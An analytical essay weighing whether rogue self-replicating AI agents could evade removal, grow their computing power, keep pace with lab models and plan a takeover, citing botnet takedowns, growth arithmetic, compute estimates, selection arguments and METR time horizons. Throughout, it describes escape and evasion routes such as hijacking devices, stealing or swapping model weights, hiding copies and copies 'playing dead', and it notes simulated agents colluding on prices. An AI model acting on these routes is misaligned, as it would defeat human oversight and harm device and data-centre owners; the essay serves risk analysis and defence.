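The strongest reason to doubt that an AI agent would be impossible to remove is that the machines that matter most are in data centres, where the owners can remove it. The owner of a data centre knows what should be running on it, pays for its electricity, and can erase its disks and reinstall everything from clean copies. Resetting a data centre is expensive, and the agent will return if nobody repairs the flaw that let it in. But the owner has a strong reason to act, because customers cannot use the chips while the agent is running on them.

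Zhou and Freeman's work suggests how much the agent would lose. They considered a network the size of the Kimwolf botnet, a criminal network that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them Android boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, those devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model. Together, the copies would produce about as much text as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A large AI company has many thousands of these chips.

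The comparison is rough. Tom's Hardware calls it messy and "not particularly intimidating". Zhou and Freeman reply that a real replicator could use a mixture of hardware and would not need a model on every device. That would raise the total, perhaps by a lot if the mixture included gaming computers, but the total would have to rise enormously to compete with a single large data centre.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in September 2026 that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, which surprised many people in cybersecurity, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). The company's experiments the following month fell far short of that. They did not show replication through commercial data centres, although The Korea Times notes that Anthropic expects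 that future systems could target the processors there.

An agent confined to cheap devices would also have to run a small model, while the people hunting it could use the best models in existence. Those models could look for the flaws the agent exploits, write repairs, and examine captured copies much faster than a human analyst. To match them, the agent would need a large model, which requires the kind of hardware that owners watch closely. It could use a provider's large model instead, but the provider could cut it off.

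The agent therefore has to trade capability against being hard to find. This tradeoff would ease if small models kept improving, since a household device might eventually run a model as capable as today's best, though the defenders' models would presumably have improved too by then. Even if defenders always had the more capable models, that would not guarantee that they could remove every copy. They could write a patch for a television box but have no way to install it if the manufacturer had gone out of business and the law barred outsiders from accessing the device.

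### What happened to a botnet with no centre

Anthropic's researchers argue that a replicator of this kind would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Police and security companies have dealt with a similar network before, a botnet called GameOver Zeus that stole banking passwords and had infected between 500,000 and a million computers by 2014. Its machines passed instructions to one another, so there was no single server to seize.

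Security researchers tried to take over the botnet in January 2013. They redirected almost all of the infected computers but missed a small number that could still receive orders through a second channel. The operator used those computers to send out an update and regained the whole network within weeks. This comes close to demonstrating that a small remnant is enough for recovery.

In June 2014 the FBI, police forces in several other countries and a group of companies tried again. This time they blocked the backup channel as well. With a court's permission, they also sent the infected computers false information about their neighbours, which made the computers connect to a government-controlled server instead. The criminals lost control of nearly all of them. About six weeks later, owners had cleaned only around a third of the infected machines, and a modified version of the malware had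 begun to circulate. The man whom US prosecutors accused of running the network was never arrested.

The operation limited the botnet but did not eliminate it. It worked because all the machines found one another by the same method, which had a weakness. An AI replicator's copies would also need a way to find one another if they were to exchange information or split a model between devices.

The comparison is less reassuring in one respect. The software on each machine could do nothing once the operator lost contact with it, whereas a copy of an AI agent could carry on by itself, find new machines and rebuild the connections. Defenders who took over the copies' communications would split up the population but would still have to deal with the separated groups. On slow devices, though, each group might need days to work out what had gone wrong.

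### How a government might respond

Technical means of removing the copies help only if somebody decides to use them in time. RAND, an American research organisation, explored that decision in a series of exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

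The participants had trouble working out who was responsible. They favoured very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, and many of those responses were incompatible. Threatening retaliation might deter a government but wouldn't deter software that nobody controls. Asking China to help with the clean-up is reasonable if a rogue AI is responsible, but it makes very little sense if China is. The copies would presumably keep spreading while people debated how to respond.

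Many participants thought the United States currently lacked the means to respond to such an attack. Some thought that if a rogue agent was behind it, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agent had already spread through so many systems.

That judgement deserves some weight, but it applies to a late stage. The scenario had the agent spread widely whatever the participants did, so they had no chance to prevent it. Their pessimism is evidence of how officials might feel once an agent has spread that far, but it doesn't show how likely such a spread is. Four discussions also cannot establish what would work technically.

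Governments in that position might consider drastic measures, such as ordering network companies to disconnect whole regions. This would slow the spread while it lasted, but the weights would remain on infected machines, and the agent could resume when the network came back unless people had used the interval to clean machines and repair flaws. Disconnection would also cut off hospitals, banks and the defenders themselves, so it could easily do more damage than an agent that had so far been only an expensive nuisance.

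The participants had more confidence in preparation. According to Smith and colleagues, the three capabilities participants most wanted were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that can keep working under attack, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Only the first would help much with finding copies, while the other two would limit the harm copies could do during the search.

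Anthropic's researchers recommend a similar mixture of making systems harder for replicators to enter and preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay", according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. They think replicators could, for example, persist as a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured devices. Once such a population is established, people seem unlikely to remove it completely, because many owners will never clean their devices. Keeping it out of data centres looks much more achievable, and an agent shut out of them would have very little computing power to become more dangerous.

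## Growing in number and keeping pace with AI that people control

An agent that survives on neglected machines is mostly a nuisance. To threaten anyone's control, it would need far more copies or much more capable ones, and probably both. Survival guarantees neither. Making copies takes resources, and the AI systems that companies and governments run keep improving whether or not the rogue agent does.

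### When a population of copies grows

The arithmetic is simplest for copies that pay their own way. Suppose a copy earns r dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run, and starting another copy costs K dollars. Each copy then saves r − c an hour. If all the savings go into new copies, and people remove a fraction d of the population every hour, the population changes at this rate:

growth per hour = (r − c)/K − d

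With invented figures of $1 for c, $1.10 for r and $500 for K, each copy saves ten cents an hour. Without removals, the population grows by 0.02% an hour, or 0.48% a day, and doubles in about 144 days. If people remove 1% of the copies a day, the population shrinks by 0.52% a day.

This is because a copy lasts 100 days on average when 1% of copies are removed each day. It saves $240 in that time, less than half the price of a replacement.

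The ARC Evals sketch of 2023 asked for an agent that earns more than it spends on upkeep. In these terms r must be greater than c, which is necessary for growth but not enough. The agent must also recover the cost of each new copy before somebody removes it. With margins this thin, small changes in the figures decide the outcome:

| Change to the example | Growth per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.48% | Doubles in 144 days |
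| People remove 1% of copies a day | −0.52% | Halves in 133 days |
| Same removal, but a new copy costs $50 | +3.8% | Doubles in 18 days |
| No removal, but earnings fall to $1.02 an hour | +0.1% | Doubles in about two years |
| No removal, but running costs rise to $1.30 an hour | None | Each copy loses 20 cents an hour |

K is probably the hardest of these figures to guess because it has to cover failed attempts and the time a new copy sits idle before it finds paying work.

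An agent pays nothing for machines it has taken over, so c is close to zero. A population of agents could therefore grow quickly by stealing machines where it could not by paying for them, though mostly on neglected machines too weak to run a good model.

### Why growth would slow down

Left alone, the population in the example would grow almost sixfold in a year. It could not sustain that rate for long, because growth would change the figures the rate depends on.

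Hardware is one constraint. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, reports that chips were in tight supply and that the hourly price of using one had risen about 30% by May 2026. In the example, the same rise would take c from $1 to $1.30, and no copy could cover its costs.

A rogue agent would also have to compete for computing power with very rich companies. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity in xAI's data centres. Buyers of that size can reserve chips years ahead at a discount, while a rogue agent would have to pay full price for whatever was left.

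The share of the world's AI computing power outside the largest developers may shrink each year. The five developers with the most computing power probably used under half of the total at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI describes a scenario in which the top two together start with a fifth of the total and expand a third faster than the industry. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

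Competition from lawful agents would push earnings down too. As long as an hour of an agent's work sells for more than it costs, companies will keep adding agents, and they can let the agents handle much of the setup while keeping the power to shut them off. Adding agents lowers the price of the work and raises the price of chips, until the work sells for little more than it costs. A rogue agent selling the same work would then have r barely above c.

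Prices already show some of this pressure. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. On one test of computer tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came within about four points of Claude Opus 4.8 at less than a fifth of the cost. On a marketplace that directs developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used in August had open weights, which means anyone with suitable machines can run them and sell the work they do.

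The argument is weaker for crime. Lawful companies do not compete to commit fraud, so an agent that committed fraud might earn much more than $1.10 an hour. But it would still compete with criminals who have obedient agents, and it would give banks and police a reason to look for it, which would raise d.

A larger population probably also raises d, because it is easier to notice. Suppose people in the example remove 0.08% of copies a day when there are only a few, and that rate rises by 0.04 percentage points for every thousand copies. Growth stops at 10,000 copies, when people remove 0.48% a day, as fast as new copies are added. Those copies would cost about $88 million a year to run. That would be a large criminal enterprise, but OpenAI's computing budget is more than 500 times that amount.

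This ceiling depends on people responding. One participant in a 2024 debate on rogue agents gave about a 60% chance that humanity would be cautious enough to hunt down and shut off every autonomous AI. If governments tolerated agents that seemed harmless, or if customers liked them, the removal rate might rise much more slowly than the example assumes.

### How much computing power a rogue population could have

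Analysts compare AI computing power by converting it into a number of H100s, the Nvidia chip that was the industry standard a few years ago. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the conversion divides each chip's peak rate of simple arithmetic operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million Google chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100s.

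Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the chips that each of the five leading American developers was using at the end of 2025, including rented ones. The last two rows add rogue populations for comparison: the invented one above, with one H100 per copy, and the network of two million cheap devices that Zhou and Freeman considered.

| Who uses it | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
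|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Invented population of 10,000 copies | 10,000 | |
| Two million hijacked devices | about 40 | |

OpenAI alone had more than 40,000 times as much computing power as the network of hijacked devices, and about 170 times as much as the hypothetical population. The comparison with the devices is rough because their figure measures text produced, while the others measure peak arithmetic. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion that OpenAI had far more.

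At the end of 2025 the world had perhaps 16 million H100 equivalents in operation, and most of the chips these five developers were not using also belonged to large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of all AI computing power. A rogue population that wanted a sizeable share would have to take or rent it from owners like these.

A rogue AI population that starts small could in principle catch up by growing faster. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A rogue population that began with 1,000 H100s and grew at the example's 0.48% a day, with no removals, would multiply by 5.8 each year. If both kept growing at these rates, the rogue population would catch up with OpenAI after about 20 years. Neither could grow that fast for that long, so the calculation mainly shows how large OpenAI's head start is.

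If the rogue population doubled every month, it would catch up in about 13 months. By then it would need more than seven million H100 equivalents, nearly half of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. The owners of that hardware would very likely notice.

### Ngo's argument about pace

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2024 that replication is not a very convincing route to catastrophe, because a rogue agent would have to do too many things at once. It would live at the margins of society and constantly fight off efforts to find it. If it grew large enough to spend large sums, it would also have to fool the police and others who watch for suspicious wealth. To stay relevant, it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with far less computing power.

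Ngo made an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Such an agent could manage all of this, and its escape would be terrible. Among agents around or slightly above human level, Ngo worried less about those that escape than about the millions that people deploy on purpose, some of which may also have harmful aims. These deployed models don't need to hide or pay for their own chips, and companies give them sensitive work, including research on the next generation of AI.

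An escaped AI would have to improve very quickly to keep pace with the best models that people control. A common measure of progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. At that rate, if an agent escaped with the best model in the world and never improved it, new closed models could handle tasks about 4.5 times as long after one year and about 20 times as long after two.

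An agent can improve without much hardware by rewriting its harness, keeping better notes or giving its model a little extra training on a narrow skill. Such changes can help a lot on particular tasks, as Zhou and Freeman found when they passed records from earlier copies to later ones. But developers can make the same changes to better models. Large gains come mostly from training new models, where computing power matters a great deal.

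Paying for one training run would not be enough either. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training, or some 870,000 H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate. In 2024 it used most of its research computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. A rogue agent would also have to run experiments to discover its own improvements. If it only copied other people's discoveries, it could skip most experiments, and the best replies to Ngo start from that possibility.

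### Stealing progress

One reply is that rogue agents would not need to do research if they could hack into the leading laboratories. They could steal the newest model weights and immediately catch up with the most advanced AI.

A theft of this kind is possible and would be very serious, but the agent would be level with the companies' AI only on the day of the theft. By Mozilla's doubling time, it would be a factor of two behind again within six months. To catch up, it would have to break into the same companies again after they had repaired whatever let it in. The companies would also still have the stolen model, and many more chips to run it on.

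The agent would need hardware to run the model it stole. For example, the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.56 terabytes according to Tom's Hardware, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more specialised chips. Many copies of an agent could share one such installation, which would lower the cost per copy. The installation would still be expensive and conspicuous, and losing it would disable every copy that relied on it.

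A slower way to take progress is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a better one. Many people in the industry believe Chinese laboratories have gained a lot this way, though several of the laboratories deny it. Distillation seems to be getting harder. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against it in October 2026 and that developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. The article estimates that Chinese models, then three to six months behind, could fall as much as nine months behind if these measures and limits on chip supplies remain effective. If companies with thousands of staff and their own data centres struggle to copy the best models, a population of fugitive AIs would presumably find it harder still.

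### Downloading progress

A rogue agent may not have to steal weights, because some developers publish theirs. An agent that replaced its model with each new open-weight release would improve at the pace of the open-weight developers without doing any research. This is the most damaging reply to Ngo's argument, because it removes the requirement that the agent improve itself.

An AI that relied on open-weight models would lag behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

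A three-month lag is small. By Mozilla's doubling time, it means closed models can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as open models can. But Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing AI could be longer.

Other measurements mostly show a longer lag. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag also depends on the skill, and the important skill for a rogue agent is breaking into computers. Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a lag of six to seven months on this skill (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for previous open-weight models.

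Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. An agent on the open internet faces problems that nobody published in advance, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

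All these figures describe models that need powerful hardware. In the Mozilla report, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla says most people who have the largest open-weight models can't run them. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

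So as long as people kept publishing weights, a rogue population could probably stay between three months and a year behind the public frontier, depending on its machines. That is much better than Ngo's argument suggests, but still a poor basis for taking over, because everyone else can download the same models, including the people looking for the rogue AI. The population would also depend on companies it does not control for better models, and governments could restrict new releases, although they could not recall old ones.

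The new model might also have different goals from the old one, because replacing the weights replaces most of what determines how the agent behaves. The agent could pass on its instructions and memories, but a different developer trained the new model, perhaps to refuse such instructions. An agent that wanted to preserve its goals would have to check or retrain each replacement, and AI laboratories have not found reliable ways to do this for their own models.

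An agent behind the frontier could still do harm. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Computer security professionals also describe many ordinary organisations, including hospitals, as easy targets for a moderately skilled attacker. The agent would compete with frontier models only where defenders use them. Elsewhere, it would only have to beat defences that may be years out of date. That might let it steal and disrupt on a large scale, but the victims own few of the chips it would need to catch up.

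### Catching up during a slowdown

Ngo's argument assumes that the laboratories keep improving their AI. If governments decided that AI had become too dangerous and ordered the laboratories to slow down, rogue agents would not obey and might catch up. A government that feared this might decide that slowing down was too risky, so the agents could remove an important option without reaching the frontier.

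Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate a major slowdown could also cut rogue agents off from most of their computing power. Both policies require governments to know who has large numbers of chips and what they are using them for.

A rogue population would be harder to restrain than a company, however, because it has no offices, no staff to question and no licence to lose, and a court cannot fine it. If it could do AI research well, it would also have a very large supply of skilled labour. A researcher who debated the point with Ngo guessed that powerful AIs in the wild would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. That is a rough personal estimate of a real setback, and it does not imply that the AIs would win.

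How quickly the agents could catch up depends on how much research needs computing power. If the laboratories stopped completely, a rogue population three months behind with a hundredth of their computing power would need 25 years to close the gap, assuming that research speed is proportional to computing power. That is likely an overestimate, because extra chips probably bring diminishing returns. If speed rose with the square root of computing power, the agents would work a tenth as fast as the laboratories had and would need two and a half years.

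A slowdown of a few months would therefore give rogue researchers little time. A pause of several years would help them more, particularly if open-weight developers were exempt and kept publishing better models. Governments planning a long pause would need to deal with both groups from the start.

### The argument from natural selection

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, co-author of *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argued in 2024 that a rogue agent could be dangerous even if it started out weak. If people cannot remove it, Segerie expects selection among its copies to push it towards a full takeover in the end. The argument builds on Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which is mainly about AI products that companies and armies compete to adopt. Applied to rogue agents, it runs roughly as follows:

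1. Copies differ from one another in their traits.
2. New copies resemble the ones they came from.
3. Copies with some traits spread faster than copies with others.
4. The traits that spread fastest are selfish ones.
5. People cannot stop or steer this process.
6. Given enough time, it produces agents that are able and inclined to take control.

The first three premises are the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. They do not mention genes, and neither does the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that selection can operate on anything that meets them. The equation gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

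Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, for instance how hard a copy is to remove, and w is the number of successors the copy leaves. A bar marks an average. The term with Cov, the covariance, is positive if copies with more of the trait leave more successors. The term with E, an average over all copies, accounts for changes in the trait between a copy and its successors.

The equation also shows where the first premise could fail. Computers can copy a file perfectly and verify the copy. If every copy is identical, z does not vary, the covariance is zero, and selection has no effect. Variation would have to come from copies that keep different notes, retrain themselves or switch models. These changes seem likely in a population that adapts, but an agent trying to ensure that its copies share its goals would have a reason to limit the variation.

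Selection may also be slower than people expect. Hendrycks imagines many generations of AI passing in minutes, but on cheap household devices, setting up one copy could take days. Suppose defenders remove ordinary copies at 1% a day, as in the earlier example, but one copy in a hundred has a variation that halves that rate. The harder-to-remove kind becomes the majority after about two and a half years. By then the whole population has shrunk by more than 98%, but most of the remaining copies are of a kind whose numbers hardly fall. Something similar happens when antibiotics kill most of the bacteria in a patient and leave the resistant ones.

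The fourth premise uses "selfish" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to be selfish. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI whose rule is to avoid getting caught breaking the law. This AI has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will tend to do better, even if it rarely uses the extra options.

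Among rogue agents, though, unambitious behaviour may spread best. Segerie cites a simulation of evolution in which digital organisms learned to play dead so that the experimenter would not eliminate them. This is good evidence that selection can produce evasion, but it also suggests that a population under constant pursuit might become quieter and less troublesome, since copies that attack power grids draw more attention than copies that do small freelance jobs.

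Most published criticism of Hendrycks concerns the fifth premise. People select AI systems deliberately, much as breeders select dogs, and they can favour obedient ones. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes critics who doubt that selection by intelligent planners would favour selfish traits, even in a ruthless market. But the same critics accept that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger society. Their objection therefore applies much better to companies' products than to rogue agents, which by definition nobody is selecting.

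Hendrycks's case is also almost entirely verbal. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized his paper for reaching such extreme conclusions without first building a formal model, even though evolutionary biology and economics are both full of them. The criticism is fair, because Lewontin's conditions establish that selection will happen, but not how strong it will be or where it will lead.

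The sixth premise is the weakest. Selection favors whatever helps a copy spread now, and it cannot favor a plan that would succeed only in ten years. Suppose half the copies in the original example put half of their savings into a long project to take over, while the rest spend all of theirs on making more copies. The planners grow at 0.24% a day and the others at 0.48%, so after five years without removals, the others outnumber the planners about 80 to one. A takeover that required sustained sacrifice from most of the population would become less likely as selection went on.

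This objection has limits. Natural selection produced human beings, who plan decades ahead, because general intelligence was useful for more immediate purposes. A population of agents might acquire general intelligence for similar reasons and then use it for something else. The agents may also already be able to plan, since people have trained them to carry out long tasks, in which case selection would only have to leave that ability intact.

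An older argument, which does not depend on evolution, is that an AI will want to preserve itself unless its designers prevent it. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical critique of Hendrycks, distinguishes this from the selection argument. A single capable agent with a lasting goal could want power because power is useful for reaching the goal. Such an agent would be dangerous from the start, and more copies would only give it more help.

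Segerie estimated a 60% chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control if agents could adapt fully, hide successfully and resist shutdown. That estimate seems high because the last step of the argument is so uncertain. Selection is a good reason to expect that a surviving population will become harder to remove, but a much weaker reason to expect that it will learn to govern.

### A forecast of 1%

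In 2026 a sceptic who broadly shared Ngo's view responded to new fears about AI worms by predicting that rogue agents would never have more than 1% of the world's computing power for inference (running trained models). The sceptic also predicted that these agents would not advance the frontier of AI models or raise the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

The reasoning is mainly that chips are valuable, so their owners will guard them and evict intruders, using better models than the intruders have. An agent could try to take a share unnoticed, but it would have to keep that share small to stay hidden.

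One per cent is still a lot of computing power. If half of the 16 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025 were running models, 1% of that half would be 80,000. That is about 2,000 times the computing power of the hijacked device network and not far below the 103,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The total has been tripling every year, so the same share could be around 240,000 by the end of 2026. Even if the forecast is right, rogue agents could still run enormous numbers of copies and do great damage.

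It also has exceptions, one of which is that the leading companies may neglect their own security, fail to test it properly or not look for hidden intruders. The forecaster acknowledged that some of this had already happened, when poor containment at OpenAI led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but considered it fixable. That confidence may be justified for data centres full of expensive chips, but it depends on companies fixing such faults before an agent exploits them for itself, which they failed to do in July.

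Another exception applies if regulators stop companies from deploying their best models. Defenders would then lose much of their advantage, and rogue agents might face an economy protected only by older systems. This partly conflicts with the case for a slowdown, though a government could halt the training of new models and still let security teams use existing ones.

The forecaster later added that the argument was mostly about agents below the frontier. A model still in training might be better than anything yet released. If it took over its developer's computers and then most of the world's AI chips, it could plausibly reach a point from which people could not recover. It would start with the computing power that other rogue agents would spend years trying to accumulate, and the defenders might have no model as good to use against it.

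## Planning over months against opposition

A rogue agent might hide for a year just by reacting to each problem as it came up. But to take over its developer's computers and then most of the world's AI chips, it would need strategic planning. It would have to choose a long course of action toward one aim and revise it as people discovered what it was doing and fought back.

Suppose an agent wants control of a company that owns data centres, and starts buying shares through intermediaries. A bank freezes one of the accounts. The company's lawyers ask who the buyer is, and the directors change the voting rules. The agent has to notice that its plan no longer works, guess what the lawyers will do next, and decide whether to wait, try something else, or give up and protect what it already has.

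Several other abilities are easy to mistake for planning over months against opposition. An agent that spends six months translating a national archive has finished a long task, but nobody was trying to stop it. A good forecaster can estimate how likely a court is to block a merger without being able to win the case. A model, like a history professor, might be able to explain every mistake Napoleon made in Russia and still make similar ones.

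### Carlsmith's two conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined what would make an AI capable of taking power in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or political strategy, and that also meet two conditions:

- **Agentic planning:** the system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
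- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

An agent could survive with little agentic planning or strategic awareness, as bacteria do. Agentic planning would allow it to give up something now for a better position later, for instance by leaving easy targets alone for months to avoid alerting the owners of better ones. Strategic awareness would help it judge which positions are worth having. Without it, an agent might spend all its savings on another thousand television boxes, which would give it no power over anyone.

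A system can meet one condition without the other. A chess engine plans very well against an opponent, but its model of the world contains only a chessboard. A chatbot can explain why some coups succeed without pursuing any aim. Today's agents meet both conditions to some degree, since they carry out plans and have learned from much writing about power. The conditions do not specify how long a plan the system can carry out or how strong an opponent it can beat.

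### What a time horizon of 27 hours means

METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it can complete half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks.

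The 27 hours is human working time, or about three and a half ordinary working days. It is not the time the model takes, and it is not how long the model can run before something goes wrong. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve relating its success to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the curve has this form:

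P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 80% of the tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, half of those that take 27 hours, and 10% of those that take 243 hours.

Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, and the same curve gives a 2.6% chance of completing a task that long. But treating the six months as 37 separate 27-hour tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, puts the chance of completing them all below one in 100 billion. The two methods agree at 27 hours but differ by a factor of billions at 1,000, so the horizon is a poor guide to plans that last for months.

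The horizon is also uncertain for the tasks it does cover. An earlier version of the test, released in January (METR, 2026), had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. On that version, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times in the November test are mostly estimates too.

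Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not represent the same amount of progress each time, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Still, METR found that horizons double every 3.6 months, faster than the 5.5 months Mozilla calculated for closed models. If that rate continued, horizons would pass 1,000 hours around the middle of 2028. An AI could then complete tasks as long as a six-month plan at least half the time. But METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems that don't change while the model works on them, and nobody is trying to make the model fail.

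### Work that a computer cannot mark

A strategist often has to act without knowing whether the last move worked. AI models have become good at coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check their answers and reward the right ones, but it may take months to find out whether a concession to a rival was wise.

METR's November tests included a few examples of this kind of work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

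AI also does worse on real work at AI labs than METR's figures suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A 27-hour horizon with β = 1 would imply success rates of about 90% and 82%.

Part of the difference may come from whose time the tests measure. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert in the subject might be up to ten times as fast. If a three-hour task for OpenAI's staff would take an outsider 30 hours, the curve predicts 47% success, which is almost exactly what OpenAI found. For a six-hour task, it predicts 31%.

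Agents also fail too often at short tasks, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Naam calculates that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's earlier results gives estimates 41 and 33 times as long. Real requests are often ambiguous, and agents' tools sometimes break. A rogue agent would face both problems and have no colleague to ask for help.

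The laboratories' figures are rising too. OpenAI's success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks was only 13% in March. Its agents have become much better at messy work in seven months, though they still fall far short of the time horizons on METR's chart.

### Running a shop for months

Running a business tests a different part of planning, because early decisions affect what is possible later. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a mini-fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), and it lost money. The Decoder reports that staff talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

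The second phase went much better. Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that money-losing weeks largely disappeared. But people could still manipulate the shopkeeper, and some of its business ideas ran into legal problems.

Some of the improvement was due to human help. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper better software, including a system for tracking customers, and kept changing the set-up throughout the second phase. A rogue agent would have to diagnose its own failures and build its own tools. The shopkeeper also faced only mild opposition, from customers who wanted low prices on items such as tungsten cubes.

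Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds suppliers who act against the agent's interests, and each model's score is an average over five runs. The agent has to stay coherent while it reads and writes many millions of tokens.

In August 2026, Andon Labs reported a contest in which three models ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street and could email one another under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three agree on a minimum price, but soon sold below it.

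This comes closer to strategic planning than a coding task does, because the models had to respond to rivals over a long period. However, a rival in the simulation could only take sales away, whereas people could freeze a rogue agent's bank account, get a warrant or change the rules.

### Wargames and negotiations

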